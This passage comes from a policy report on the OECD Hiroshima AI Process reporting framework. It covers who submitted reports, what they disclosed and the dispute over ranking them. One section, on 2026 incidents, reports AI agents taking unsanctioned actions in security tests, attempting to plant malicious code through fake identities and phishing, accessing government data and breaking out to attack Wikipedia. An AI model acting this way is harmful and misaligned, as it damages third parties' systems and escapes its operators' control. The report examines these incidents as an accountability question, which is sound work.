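| Enterprise technology, IT services and telecoms | 14: Amazon, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, Milestone, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Salesforce, SoftBank, TELUS, TELUS Digital | 12: Criteo, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenText, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
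| Start-ups and younger AI or software companies | 4: ABEJA, AI21, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks | 6: Cohere, Jus Mundi, League, Malt, Ubie, Zaion |
| Consultancies | 1: Data Privacy and AI | 3: Artefact, Data Privacy and AI, EuroAIGuard Conseil |
| Others | 2: Fayston Preparatory School, West Lake | 3: Excelya, Fayston Preparatory School, RATP |
| Unclassified | 1: MGOIT | 8: By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Felaris Global, Karavela, MGOIT, Odysai, OneTreck, SUHUL |

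Some of the boundaries are debatable. Amazon and Microsoft train large models of their own, so a broader definition of frontier developer would include them. They are listed here under enterprise technology because they are better known for selling cloud services and software to other businesses.

The large technology companies form a fairly stable core. All three frontier developers returned, as did ten of the 14 companies in the enterprise group. None of the four start-ups from the first round had reported again, but six different ones had joined. Among the smallest participants, MGOIT and the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, both micro enterprises, reported twice, as did Fayston, the South Korean school. The groups are so small that one or two late reports could change these patterns, particularly since three of the four missing start-ups had pledged to return.

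The newcomers also do different things with AI. League and Ubie work in healthcare, Jus Mundi sells a legal research service, Zaion automates customer service, Excelya runs clinical research for other companies, and RATP runs buses and trains. Most of them probably build applications on other companies' models or use AI in their own operations. The OECD wanted version 2.0 to bring in this wider range of participants. Cohere, from Canada, is the only newcomer known mainly for training general-purpose language models.

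No university has reported in either round, although academics have contributed to the scheme in other ways. The "academic institutions" in the OECD's description seem to have been Fayston and West Lake.

### Organisations that helped design the framework

The OECD lists 17 members of the task force that informed version 1, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 reported in the first round. If Google counts once, seven of 16 members reported in that round. OpenText's report in 2026 raised the number of members that had reported at least once to eight.

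The other eight have never reported. Three of them are not companies that sell AI systems: the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and the non-profit SaferAI. A framework for describing how an organisation manages the risks of its own AI may have little to offer them, so counting them as failures would be harsh. The other five are companies:

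- Databricks, an American data and AI platform
- iGenius, an Italian AI company
- Leonardo, an Italian defence and aerospace group
- Meta
- Mistral AI, a French model developer

Eight of the 13 companies on the task force have reported. Three of them are the frontier developers that reported in both rounds. A fourth, Amazon, reported only in the first.

Companies that agreed to advise the OECD were probably more interested in the framework from the start. That may explain why they reported at a higher rate than AI companies as a whole, of which only a tiny fraction has reported. Helping to design the scheme may also have made them more likely to join, but the record isn't enough to separate the two effects.

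Meta and xAI are the most prominent frontier developers that have neither pledged nor reported. Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 but had not reported by 30 November. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers are also missing, but China meets none of the framework's eligibility conditions, so their absence doesn't show that they chose not to take part.

### Did host governments bring in the members?

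The country totals suggest that organisations report when their own government is promoting the scheme. Japan started the Hiroshima process and had the most submitters in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and went from no submitters to ten.

The French government tried to recruit developers. Its press file for the digital ministers' meeting, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), listed among its aims speeding up the Hiroshima process by getting developers to share their risk management practices publicly. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris the day before the ministers met, and the pledge list it released the next day included many French companies.

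That list seems to have mattered more in France than elsewhere. Seven of the ten French submitters had pledged in May, compared with three of the nine newcomers from other countries. A recruitment drive that first gathered pledges and then turned some of them into reports would produce this pattern. Many of the pledges had not yet led to reports, though, so such a drive may have been better at collecting pledges than at getting questionnaires finished.

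The simpler form, introduced at the same time, doesn't alone explain why more than half of the newcomers were French. It was available everywhere, and no other country gained more than three new submitters. But it may have helped attract French firms by making the government's request easier to accept.

France also hosted the launch of version 1, but no French organisation reported in 2025, so hosting was evidently not enough. In 2026 the French government made reporting an explicit aim, the questionnaire was shorter, and companies had seen others go first. Any of those changes could explain the difference between the two years.

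The Japanese government's involvement was a long effort rather than a single campaign. Japan no longer held the G7 presidency in 2025, but it had set up the HAIP Friends Group, a network of supportive countries, and it hosted the group's first meeting in Tokyo that February. There it launched a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 26 community members as of October 2025. Seventeen are companies, and 13 of those reported in the first round, the same 13 that had pledged in February. The other four were Adobe, Palo Alto Networks, and the Japanese arms of Box and Oracle.

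The companies made their pledges about three weeks before the community existed, so it can't have prompted them. The striking overlap more likely arose because the same companies were already in contact with the Japanese government and were willing to support both projects. Six of the 13 are American, so Japan's influence may also have reached beyond Japanese companies.

Other countries fit the explanation less well:

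- Italy held the presidency in 2024, the year of the OECD's first pilot. It was not among the ten participating countries that the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) names. No Italian organisation has reported since.
- Canada held the presidency in 2025. Two related Canadian companies reported that year, both before the leaders' summit in June. The number rose to four only in 2026, after the presidency had passed to France.
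- India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Infosys co-hosted a session on the framework in New Delhi that month with the OECD and Japan's ministry, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. But Infosys had reported seven weeks earlier, and no other Indian organisation has followed.
- The United States did not hold the presidency in any of these years, yet it had seven submitters in each round. Five of the seven in 2025 had served on the OECD's task force, which may be a better explanation for them than anything their government did.

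A government's general support seems to do little by itself to get organisations to report. The Friends Group had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Organisations from only 11 countries have ever reported. Some members with no submitters may have few or no eligible organisations, but one of them, the United Kingdom, has a large AI industry.

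The host-government explanation is therefore strongest in a narrow form, that a government can quickly raise the number of companies reporting by actively asking them to. Even this rests mostly on France. Testing it properly would require knowing which companies officials approached and how often similar companies joined without being asked, and the counts include neither. They also don't show whether a French start-up reported to please a ministry or to impress a customer. Six of Japan's nine first-round submitters stayed on after the initial push. A comparable test for France will come in 2027, when its ten submitters are due to report again under another country's presidency.

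## What different kinds of participants disclose

The OECD and a group of outside researchers have studied what different kinds of organisations wrote in their HAIP reports. According to Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's first report was 10 pages long and Microsoft's was 60, although both companies answered the same 39 questions. MGOIT, the Romanian micro enterprise, wrote more than twice as much as Anthropic. Some of the companies with the most to disclose put very little of it in their reports.

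### How researchers analysed the reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito (OECD, September 2025), compares practices in the first 20 reports under the framework's seven themes. The sample consists of the 19 reports from that spring and, judging by the publication dates, the one from TELUS Digital. It includes all three frontier developers but not Amazon, Hitachi, Milestone or ABEJA, which reported later. The OECD summary of the paper mostly gives frequencies as "many", "most" or "a small number" of organisations, so it gives only a rough idea of how common each practice is.

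Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, reviewed 24 reports for their January 2026 study. They recorded each report's length, scope and perspective, and described how answers varied by kind of organisation. They also drew on earlier analyses, a survey and interviews. They did not say how many companies fitted each description, and some groups were tiny. Only six of the 24 organisations had fewer than 250 employees, so one or two unusual reports could skew the findings about small firms.

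Two OECD blog posts from November and December 2026 cover the first 31 reports under version 2.0. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, gives exact counts of reported practices. All these studies describe what organisations wrote, which may differ from what they do.

### Length, links and blank answers

In the page counts that Bogen and colleagues collected, the length of a report depended little on the organisation's size or business. The table below sorts the page counts by the groups used in the participation records.

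| Kind of organisation | Reports | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | 10 pages | 28 | 30 |
| Enterprise technology, IT services and telecoms | 13 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Start-ups and younger AI companies | 4 | 10 | 12.5 | 27 |
| Consultancies, others and unclassified | 4 | 9 | 13.5 | 22 |

Reports from large organisations had a median length of 18 pages, compared with 13.5 for those from small and medium-sized ones. The difference between countries was greater. None of the nine Japanese reports exceeded 18 pages, while five of the seven American reports had at least 23. National habits of corporate disclosure might explain this, but the Japanese and American groups also contain different kinds of companies.

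Bogen and colleagues report that TELUS Digital submitted the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked multiple sections "not applicable," saying it did not deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD defines such systems so broadly that another company with the same products might have answered every section.

About a third of the organisations linked extensively to other documents. Some answered a question and then linked to further detail, while others gave only a link. Larger companies, which already had many public documents, tended to link more. Smaller organisations had less to link to and wrote more of their answers in the report.

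### Frontier developers

According to Bogen and colleagues, some developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how those policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to their own websites.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers do little more than direct readers to the company's Transparency Hub or another of its documents, and one answer is just "yes". Only two answers explain a practice without sending readers elsewhere. They cover staff training on safety and security policies, and how the company tells users that they are dealing with an AI system. Anthropic left all seven boxes for further comments empty.

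OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published nine minutes later, describes testing at greater length. Both companies had to explain how they test whether a model is ready to leave development, for example through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic answered with one sentence naming a section of its hub, while OpenAI wrote five paragraphs. OpenAI said that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them, had worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. For several months, they had access to versions of the model from different stages of training. The company also named METR and Apollo, two independent groups that had tested its o1 model, and linked to the document containing their findings.

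OpenAI's answer contains specific claims that readers can check, while readers of Anthropic's answer must open another website to find any. But OpenAI did not say in its answer how often testers got past the model's safeguards, or what result would have stopped the launch. Elsewhere in the report, it gave a more general rule that models with a "High" capability score need sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy them, and models with a "Critical" score need them before OpenAI can develop them further. The OECD found such capability thresholds among organisations that develop highly capable models.

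OpenAI's report uses almost the same passage twice in its first third, in its answers on identifying risks and on data quality. The passage describes aligning a model with human preferences, red-teaming it and monitoring its use. It is relevant to both questions, but repeating it makes the report longer without adding information, which is another reason to be careful about using page counts to measure disclosure.

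Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may prefer to control what they disclose through documents they publish and maintain themselves. A more charitable explanation is that these companies had already described their practices at length and saw little point in repeating them. Anthropic publishes far more about its risks than it includes in its HAIP report. Its August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

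But linking causes problems even when the linked document is thorough, because a company can change a web page after filing its report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that most of the 2025 answers refer to, now discusses how the company complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI enacted after Anthropic had reported. The current page may be more useful to a customer, but a researcher can't rely on it to show what Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025. To trace how the company's practices changed, the researcher would need an archived copy.

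### Technology and telecoms companies

Enterprise technology companies gave the fullest accounts of their procedures. Bogen and colleagues found that these companies described dedicated AI safety teams, automated testing and how their practices matched several outside standards. They already answer detailed questions from business customers, which probably helps, and they have the staff to gather answers from legal, security and engineering teams.

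Telecoms operators and IT services firms were methodical too, but they mostly explained how AI fitted into their existing risk management. Their reports emphasised ethics committees, security protocols, legal reviews and compliance with national regulations, and contained little about risks specific to AI, such as dangerous capabilities in frontier models. This approach is reasonable for a company that uses AI to handle customer calls, but if a company trains its own large models, an existing review process may not assess what a new model can do.

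The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a post about the first 19 reports, found that consumer-facing companies often publish documents about their models' capabilities and limits, while business-to-business firms often share this information privately with clients. Disclosure about training data was especially uneven. Some developers had thoroughly documented their open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but others, particularly business-to-business providers, disclosed less.

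The prediction that companies selling to businesses should be the most eager to report may not always hold, because a large customer can ask about safety during contract negotiations and get an answer that competitors never see. A public report is more useful to small customers, who lack that bargaining power, and to companies still deciding which suppliers to approach.

### Small firms

The OECD found that larger companies tended to write about systemic risks, such as societal bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sector. Larger technology firms also had more advanced ways of evaluating risk. The difference in topics may reflect what the companies make more than how diligent they are. A firm that makes software for one industry has good reason to worry about errors in that industry and may have no product that could cause harm across society.

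Bogen and colleagues report that many smaller developers gave detailed answers about risk assessment and testing but wrote little about governance. They suggest limited resources and less mature processes as possible causes. Readers cannot tell from a short answer whether a firm's governance is poor. In a firm of eight people, the person who tests the system may sit next to the person who decides whether to release it, and a formal committee would add little. It is also possible that nobody there has the independence to stop a release that the founder wants.

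Some small firms wrote their reports almost like audits, citing many standards to show that they were more mature than their size suggested. Others mixed useful information with promotion of their compliance expertise. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, filed the shortest report. It supports AI development rather than carrying it out, so it outlined how it advises clients.

The OECD's list puts a small consultancy's name alongside Google's, so the consultancy gains more from this publicity than Google does. That may be why some very small firms accept a burden that should, in theory, deter them. For the same reason, a small firm's presence on the list isn't strong evidence of its safety practices. A report written partly to win customers can still be informative if it names the standards the firm follows and the tests it runs.

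Bogen and colleagues found that small application providers also had trouble finding some of the answers, because the relevant information was often spread among clients and partners. A missing answer can still be useful to a customer, because it shows that the supplier can't answer questions about the model underneath its product.

### Practices, plans and results

Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or testing. The distinction matters most where a technology is still new. The OECD found that larger firms were piloting watermarks and cryptographic signatures, which help people identify AI-generated content, but that few had adopted them. If a company says it "works on" watermarking, a reader could easily assume its products already have it.

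Careful wording can have the same effect when a practice is established. OpenAI wrote that red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically" and that important findings from monitoring "can be fed back" into model updates. It described both as options, without committing to a frequency or saying whether it had ever used a finding this way. By contrast, OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o and describes that testing.

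Few reports included figures such as error rates or benchmark results, so readers had little evidence of whether the practices worked. This was partly because many items on the questionnaire asked only whether an organisation did something. Companies could answer a question on privacy just by saying that they had a privacy policy. Bogen and colleagues noticed the same problem with questions about accountability, where answers gave little sense of who was responsible for what.

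A stricter form could ask when a practice began, which products it covers and when the organisation last used it. Bogen and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations distinguish current measures from planned ones and state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what they found. These details would help readers without forcing a company to disclose commercially sensitive results.

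### AI agents in the 2026 reports

The new questions on AI agents produced some of the most precise findings so far. According to the OECD, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these 26:

- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 (62%) describe how they address agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.
- Eight (31%) describe assessments that go beyond the model to consider the tools, data, memory and other systems that an agent can reach.

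The last figure is low considering how agents cause harm. A model that gives a wrong answer in a chat window may mislead one person, but it could also delete files or send messages if it has the access to do so, so assessing the model alone misses much of the risk. Some of the other 18 organisations may carry out broader assessments they haven't described, but a customer can't assume that they do.

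One of the most specific answers came from a micro enterprise, which said in one sentence that it examines each AI tool to see which connectors and other tools the system can reach, and what it "could do without human action". Even such a short disclosure is useful, because a customer could ask the firm to show its list for a particular product. The firm probably has only a few tools to examine, so its task is much easier than that of a company with agents in thousands of product releases.

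### What the 2026 reports could have covered

Several AI agents caused trouble outside their test environments in 2026. Checking their developers' reports for an explanation is a weaker test than it appears because of the reports' timing.

The OECD lists the 2026 reports of Anthropic and Google under the second quarter and OpenAI's under the third. These periods seem to be based on submission dates, since NTT's first report is listed under the first quarter of 2025 although it was published on 11 April. The 2026 reports began arriving in June, so Anthropic and Google probably filed theirs that month and OpenAI between July and September.

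The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cyber evaluations from 25 to 28 July. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities and phishing emails to win a developer's approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute tested with its cyber safety filters off, took the other two. If Anthropic filed in June, it could not have included these incidents, and their omission would not be evidence of how open the company is.

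What OpenAI can disclose in a report depends partly on the month it files. In June, one of its agents gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing *The Guardian*, says that the company learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. A report filed in July therefore could not have mentioned the incident, but by late September OpenAI could have included it, so leaving it out would have been a choice.

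The same is true of a breakout in spring 2026 that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), the breakout had gone unreported. By 5 September OpenAI was promising a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, so from then on secrecy would no longer have been a good reason to omit the incident from a HAIP report. None of these incidents involved Google's agents, so they can't be used to test Google's report.

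An earlier lapse is a fairer test of Anthropic's disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. The lapse ended before June, so the company could have included it in its HAIP report if it already knew.

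Disclosure is often slow and incomplete. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

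The questionnaire also made it easy to leave incidents out. Version 1 asked how organisations respond to incidents, whether they keep records of their response and how they share information with others. These questions are about procedures, so a company could answer them all without naming an incident. Anthropic, for example, answered the question about sharing incident information by linking to its hub and mentioning an information-sharing agreement with other developers. Version 2.0 asks more directly about the risks of agents, but the reports are annual, so incidents from the summer of 2026 may not appear in some companies' reports until the middle of 2027.

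### Comparing organisations of different kinds

If one of two AI suppliers gives a longer answer on data quality mainly because it trains its own model, a bank choosing between them might mistake the length for a sign of greater care.

Reports also differed in scope. Of the 24 in the study by Bogen and colleagues, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Only 123 of the 276 possible pairs of reports have the same scope. Many of those pairs include a model developer and a company that only uses AI, so even fewer allow a close comparison.

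Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also attributes the wide variation in the first 20 reports partly to the unstructured form. The form and the mix of participants reinforce each other. An open question would produce roughly similar answers if every participant were in the same business, but schools, telecoms companies and frontier developers each decide separately what the question is about.

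Poor comparability can discourage careful companies from joining, because outsiders struggle to see that their practices are better. Bogen and colleagues note that companies with weaker practices may also prefer reports to remain hard to compare. Participants told the OECD that they strongly objected to a ranking of reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. This concern is valid as long as nobody verifies the content, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But companies that would do badly in an accurate ranking also have an interest in objecting.

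Version 2.0 separates questions by role and combines tick-boxes with free text. The OECD says the combination lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The results on agents are a clear improvement on the vague proportions of 2025. But the 26 organisations with agents range from one with a handful of internal research agents to one with agentic features across thousands of releases. Both count equally if they report the same practice, even though a failure at the second could affect far more people.

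Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* already contained a yes-or-no question about whether organisations use incident reports to help identify risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both answered "yes". Their answers are comparable, but they don't help a reader distinguish between the companies.

Microsoft, which worked on the task force behind version 2.0, has called consistent measurement a major gap in the sector, according to IT Brief Australia. Shared tests would let readers compare results as well as procedures. Participants in different roles would need different tests, though, because a customer would learn little about how RATP uses AI to run its buses and trains from a test for dangerous capabilities in a new model.

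A simpler improvement would be to help readers find organisations like their own. Bogen and colleagues recommended filters for company size, type of organisation and topic. The OECD site offers searches by keyword, country and reporting period, so a small healthcare company that wants to see how its peers manage risk must still work out which organisations are its peers. Even with better filters, it would find few close matches. More reports from small healthcare companies would help it more than another ten from telecoms operators, so the mix of members would be less of a problem if each group were larger.

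## The reasons organisations give for taking part or not

HAIP reports differ so much partly because companies wrote them for different readers. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) bases this finding on interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report.

Seven of the companies were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers, from three Japanese universities, held the interviews by video in April and May 2025, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each company. They usually spoke to the one or two people who had drafted the company's report. Interviewees were promised anonymity and gave their personal views rather than their employers' positions. On 3 June most of them met academics and government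 officials at the University of Tokyo to discuss the findings.

### Five audiences

Ema and colleagues identified five audiences, each with its own motive:

| Audience | What companies hope to gain | What this means for the report |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies, such as the OECD and G7 partners | Recognition, and a visible role in AI governance | It shows that the company follows emerging international norms |
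| National policymakers and regulators | Trust, and some influence over future rules | It explains who is responsible for AI and how the company manages risk |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts and clearer responsibility for risks | It gives technical detail for engineers and compliance officers |
| The public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand | It uses plain language and familiar examples |
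| The company's own staff | A shared understanding of AI governance | Much of the benefit comes from preparing it |

The researchers did not count how many companies named each audience, so it is unclear from the interviews which motive is most common. They wrote that "many" interviewees valued the internal benefits. To answer the questionnaire, the legal, technical and management teams had to agree on who was responsible for what. Several Japanese companies also described this coordination as a significant challenge.

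Internal benefits better explain why companies return than why they first joined, because the OECD reports that several participants called these benefits unexpected. Companies that joined later may have done so for these benefits, since *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, now presents internal capacity-building and coordination as part of the scheme's value.

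Companies that wrote for policymakers wanted to show that they were ready for oversight and hoped to influence the rules. Some also hoped that governments would align their laws with the framework, so that companies would have fewer separate reports to write. This was a current issue in Japan, where parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, just after the interviews. These companies seem to have expected regulation and wanted to shape it rather than prevent it, though a company that hoped to prevent a law would be unlikely to tell researchers who were about to present their findings to government officials.

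The interviews covered 11 of the first 19 organisations to submit reports. All 11 were large companies that had pledged to report when the framework opened. The researchers also contacted the other eight but had not been able to interview them by late June. These were Anthropic, TELUS, AI21, KYP.ai, Fayston Preparatory School, MGOIT, Data Privacy and AI, and West Lake. They include all three micro enterprises and both medium-sized organisations in the 19. The idea that very small firms report to attract customers is therefore based only on what they wrote in their reports.

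The way the interviews were conducted may also have affected the answers. The researchers interviewed some companies together, and people may be less frank about their employer's motives in front of another company. In a few cases, the researchers spoke only to someone from a company's Japanese branch, who may not have known why headquarters decided to report.

### What companies say in public

Companies have also explained their reasons in blog posts, speeches and press releases. The people giving these reasons all have an interest in making customers and governments think well of their employers or members.

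Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, has given two reasons for taking part. *Building a responsible AI future*, its guest post for the OECD, says that enterprise customers require trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. In July 2026 Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, put more emphasis on regulation. She wrote in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the patchwork of national rules is a primary hurdle to responsible AI adoption, and complained that countries define risk and transparency differently. Salesforce operates in many countries, so it would save work if several governments accepted the same report.

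Microsoft's representative Hector de Rivoire gave a security reason at the launch of version 2.0. Alliancy reports that he called structured information sharing indispensable to collective resilience and warned that AI models were rapidly getting better at finding software vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for sharing information, and it helps explain Microsoft's general support for transparency. It explains the company's decision to use this form less well, because a public questionnaire that companies fill in once a year is a slow way to warn others about a new vulnerability.

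At the same event, Cohere's speaker said that businesses and governments need trust before they adopt a new technology, and Zalando's speaker described transparency as the only way to keep customers' trust. Both companies had pledged to report, but only Cohere had done so by the end of November. For now, Zalando's statement suggests what it thinks customers want to hear but doesn't show what it will disclose.

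OpenText's chief executive, Ayman Antoun, said that by taking part, the company would help the framework reflect how large organisations actually use AI agents. He also called the decision a natural extension of the company's 35 years of work on data. But OpenText had already advised the OECD on version 1 without submitting a report, so a wish to influence the framework doesn't fully explain why it joined in 2026. The company also mentioned its 120,000 business and government customers in its press release, which suggests it had them in mind too.

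Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, welcomed the framework as a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). It supported efforts to make national rules more compatible, and stressed that companies share information voluntarily and at their own discretion. Its members would benefit from a common format that reduces paperwork, but would lose some of that discretion if governments made the format compulsory.

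*From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, a guest post in the business section of the OECD's blog, also praises voluntary reporting as more adaptable than legally binding reporting. It compares HAIP reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions. The comparison is awkward because banking rules require many of those disclosures and supervisors can act on them.

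A company that joined to please a ministry, keep up with a competitor or prevent a law would have little reason to say so, so public statements can't rule out those motives. The statements are better evidence of which reasons companies consider respectable. Most of these speakers mentioned customers or compatible rules, and both reasons also came up in the anonymous Tokyo interviews.

### The dispute over ranking

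At the June 2025 meeting, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating HAIP reports and a sample ranking. Some participants strongly objected. In their paper, the researchers advised against simple rankings and cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. They worried that companies would focus on improving their scores, making AI development less transparent.

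Suppose a ranking gives a company one point for each of ten practices it reports. A careless company that has five of them but claims all ten will rank above a careful company that has eight and reports eight. The careful company learns that reporting honestly put it at a disadvantage, and next year it either exaggerates or stops taking part.

Reports are even harder to rank because companies write them for different audiences. A telecoms company that explains its AI to the public in plain language might score badly for technical detail, and a software company that writes for engineers might score badly for clarity, even though both reports could serve their readers well. Ema and colleagues also found that companies meant different things by words such as "safety" and "quality", so similar answers could describe different practices. They wanted any evaluation to consider a company's industry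 and cultural background.

The argument for ranking is that it gives companies a reason to have better practices than their peers, since they get little credit for this when reports are hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues argue that a reporting scheme can help its early members stand out, but becomes more valuable once readers can tell the best performers from those with a lot to improve.

Some stakeholders in the Tokyo study wanted organisations to be praised simply for submitting a report. That would probably attract more members, but if a 60-page report and a page of links earn the same praise, the praise gives organisations no reason to write the longer report. One participant recognised part of this problem, saying that some consistency might be necessary to keep the framework credible.

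The objections came from the companies at the meeting, which would themselves have been ranked. The researchers' description of the other attendees mentions officials, members of Japan's AI Safety Institute and academic experts, but no customers, who might have welcomed a quick way to compare suppliers. The objections are good evidence that a ranking would annoy current members, but weaker evidence that it would drive them out, because nobody has tried it.

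Other people can rank the reports even if the OECD declines to, because the reports are public. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make it easier to count practices and so to produce the crude ranking that companies feared. A better ranking would compare companies in the same role and count only practices for which they provide evidence, such as published test results. In the example above, the careless company could then earn at most five points, and the careful company would overtake it by documenting six of its eight practices.

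Ema and colleagues accept that someone should verify what companies report, but suggest that audits and quality assurance might work better outside HAIP. If auditors verified the reports, the strongest objection to ranking would be much weaker.

### Asking organisations that did not report

The Tokyo study covered only companies that had reported, so it couldn't explain why others stayed out. Bogen and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a survey that received 110 responses. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They sought out organisations that knew about the framework but had not reported, as well as people who knew little about it.

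About half of survey respondents were familiar with the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower among eligible companies as a whole, because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which were more likely to reach people who already follow AI policy. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation, and most researchers never have to decide whether a company should report. The survey can therefore identify obstacles but not how many companies face each one.

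The wording of the questions also limited what non-submitters could explain. Bogen and colleagues asked those who knew the framework which questions or sections might be difficult or discourage organisations from submitting. They also asked whether the respondent would consider submitting in future. They did not ask directly why the respondent's own organisation had not submitted. Someone whose legal department had vetoed a report, or whose chief executive saw no point in one, had no obvious place to say so. The survey was therefore more likely to reveal problems with the form than objections to the idea of reporting.

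Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all reported under HAIP, give unrestricted funding to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings. The study criticises reports from large developers, so there is no clear sign that it favours them.

### Obstacles for small organisations

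Bogen and colleagues heard that small and medium-sized enterprises may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete a report even if they want to. The open-ended questions added to the work, because a firm had to decide what to include and how to present it before writing. More staff wouldn't solve every problem, because a small firm's clients and partners have some of the answers.

Some specialised firms mistakenly thought the framework was mainly for developers of foundation models. Business at OECD's April 2025 statement described it as aimed specifically at organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, although the OECD's definition was broad enough to cover much simpler ones. A small firm relying on that statement could reasonably have concluded that it was not expected to report.

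Version 2.0 addresses several of these complaints. Bogen and colleagues had suggested going further by adding a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations that would struggle with the main questionnaire. This would let the OECD keep difficult questions for large developers while asking less of other organisations. But readers would need to see which version a company had completed, or a developer that could answer the full questionnaire might choose the easier one.

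Other organisations do not take part because they are ineligible. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments belong to the HAIP Friends Group but whose organisations fell outside the eligibility rules. Eligibility was uncertain for three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) because they belong to the European Union, which adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Companies in these countries that have not reported may therefore have no objection to the framework.

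### Obstacles for large organisations

Large companies have more staff, but more people must agree. The best evidence about them comes from the Tokyo interviews. Some companies could answer mostly by reorganising information they had already published, while others had to collect new data and prepare extra documents. Several interviewees said people in their organisations did not understand why the framework mattered. Whoever drafted the report therefore had to persuade colleagues to spend time on it before asking them for answers.

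Interviewees also did not know how much detail to give. Companies that sell to other businesses often had suitable documents for clients but were less used to explaining the same things to the general public.

Duplication mainly affects companies that already answer to several governments or have signed other commitments. Bogen and colleagues say that the framework can't reach its full potential until the OECD deals with concerns about cost, duplication and the framework's place among other schemes. In October 2024, before the launch, the G7 Italian Presidency announced plans to compare existing reporting frameworks and remove overlaps where possible. Large companies were still calling for more compatible rules in 2026.

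Large companies may also have more to lose from being compared, because a weak answer from a well-known developer could attract critical coverage. This is an inference from companies' incentives, and no interviewee is on record giving it as a reason for not taking part.

The results of version 2.0 suggest that complaints about the form only partly explain why organisations don't report. Most first-time pledgers had still not reported six months later, although they knew about the framework and had publicly said they would use it. Many probably considered the report worth promising but less urgent than their other work. A shorter form can reduce the work of reporting, but an organisation also needs a reason not to put it off.

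### Incentives that might attract more members

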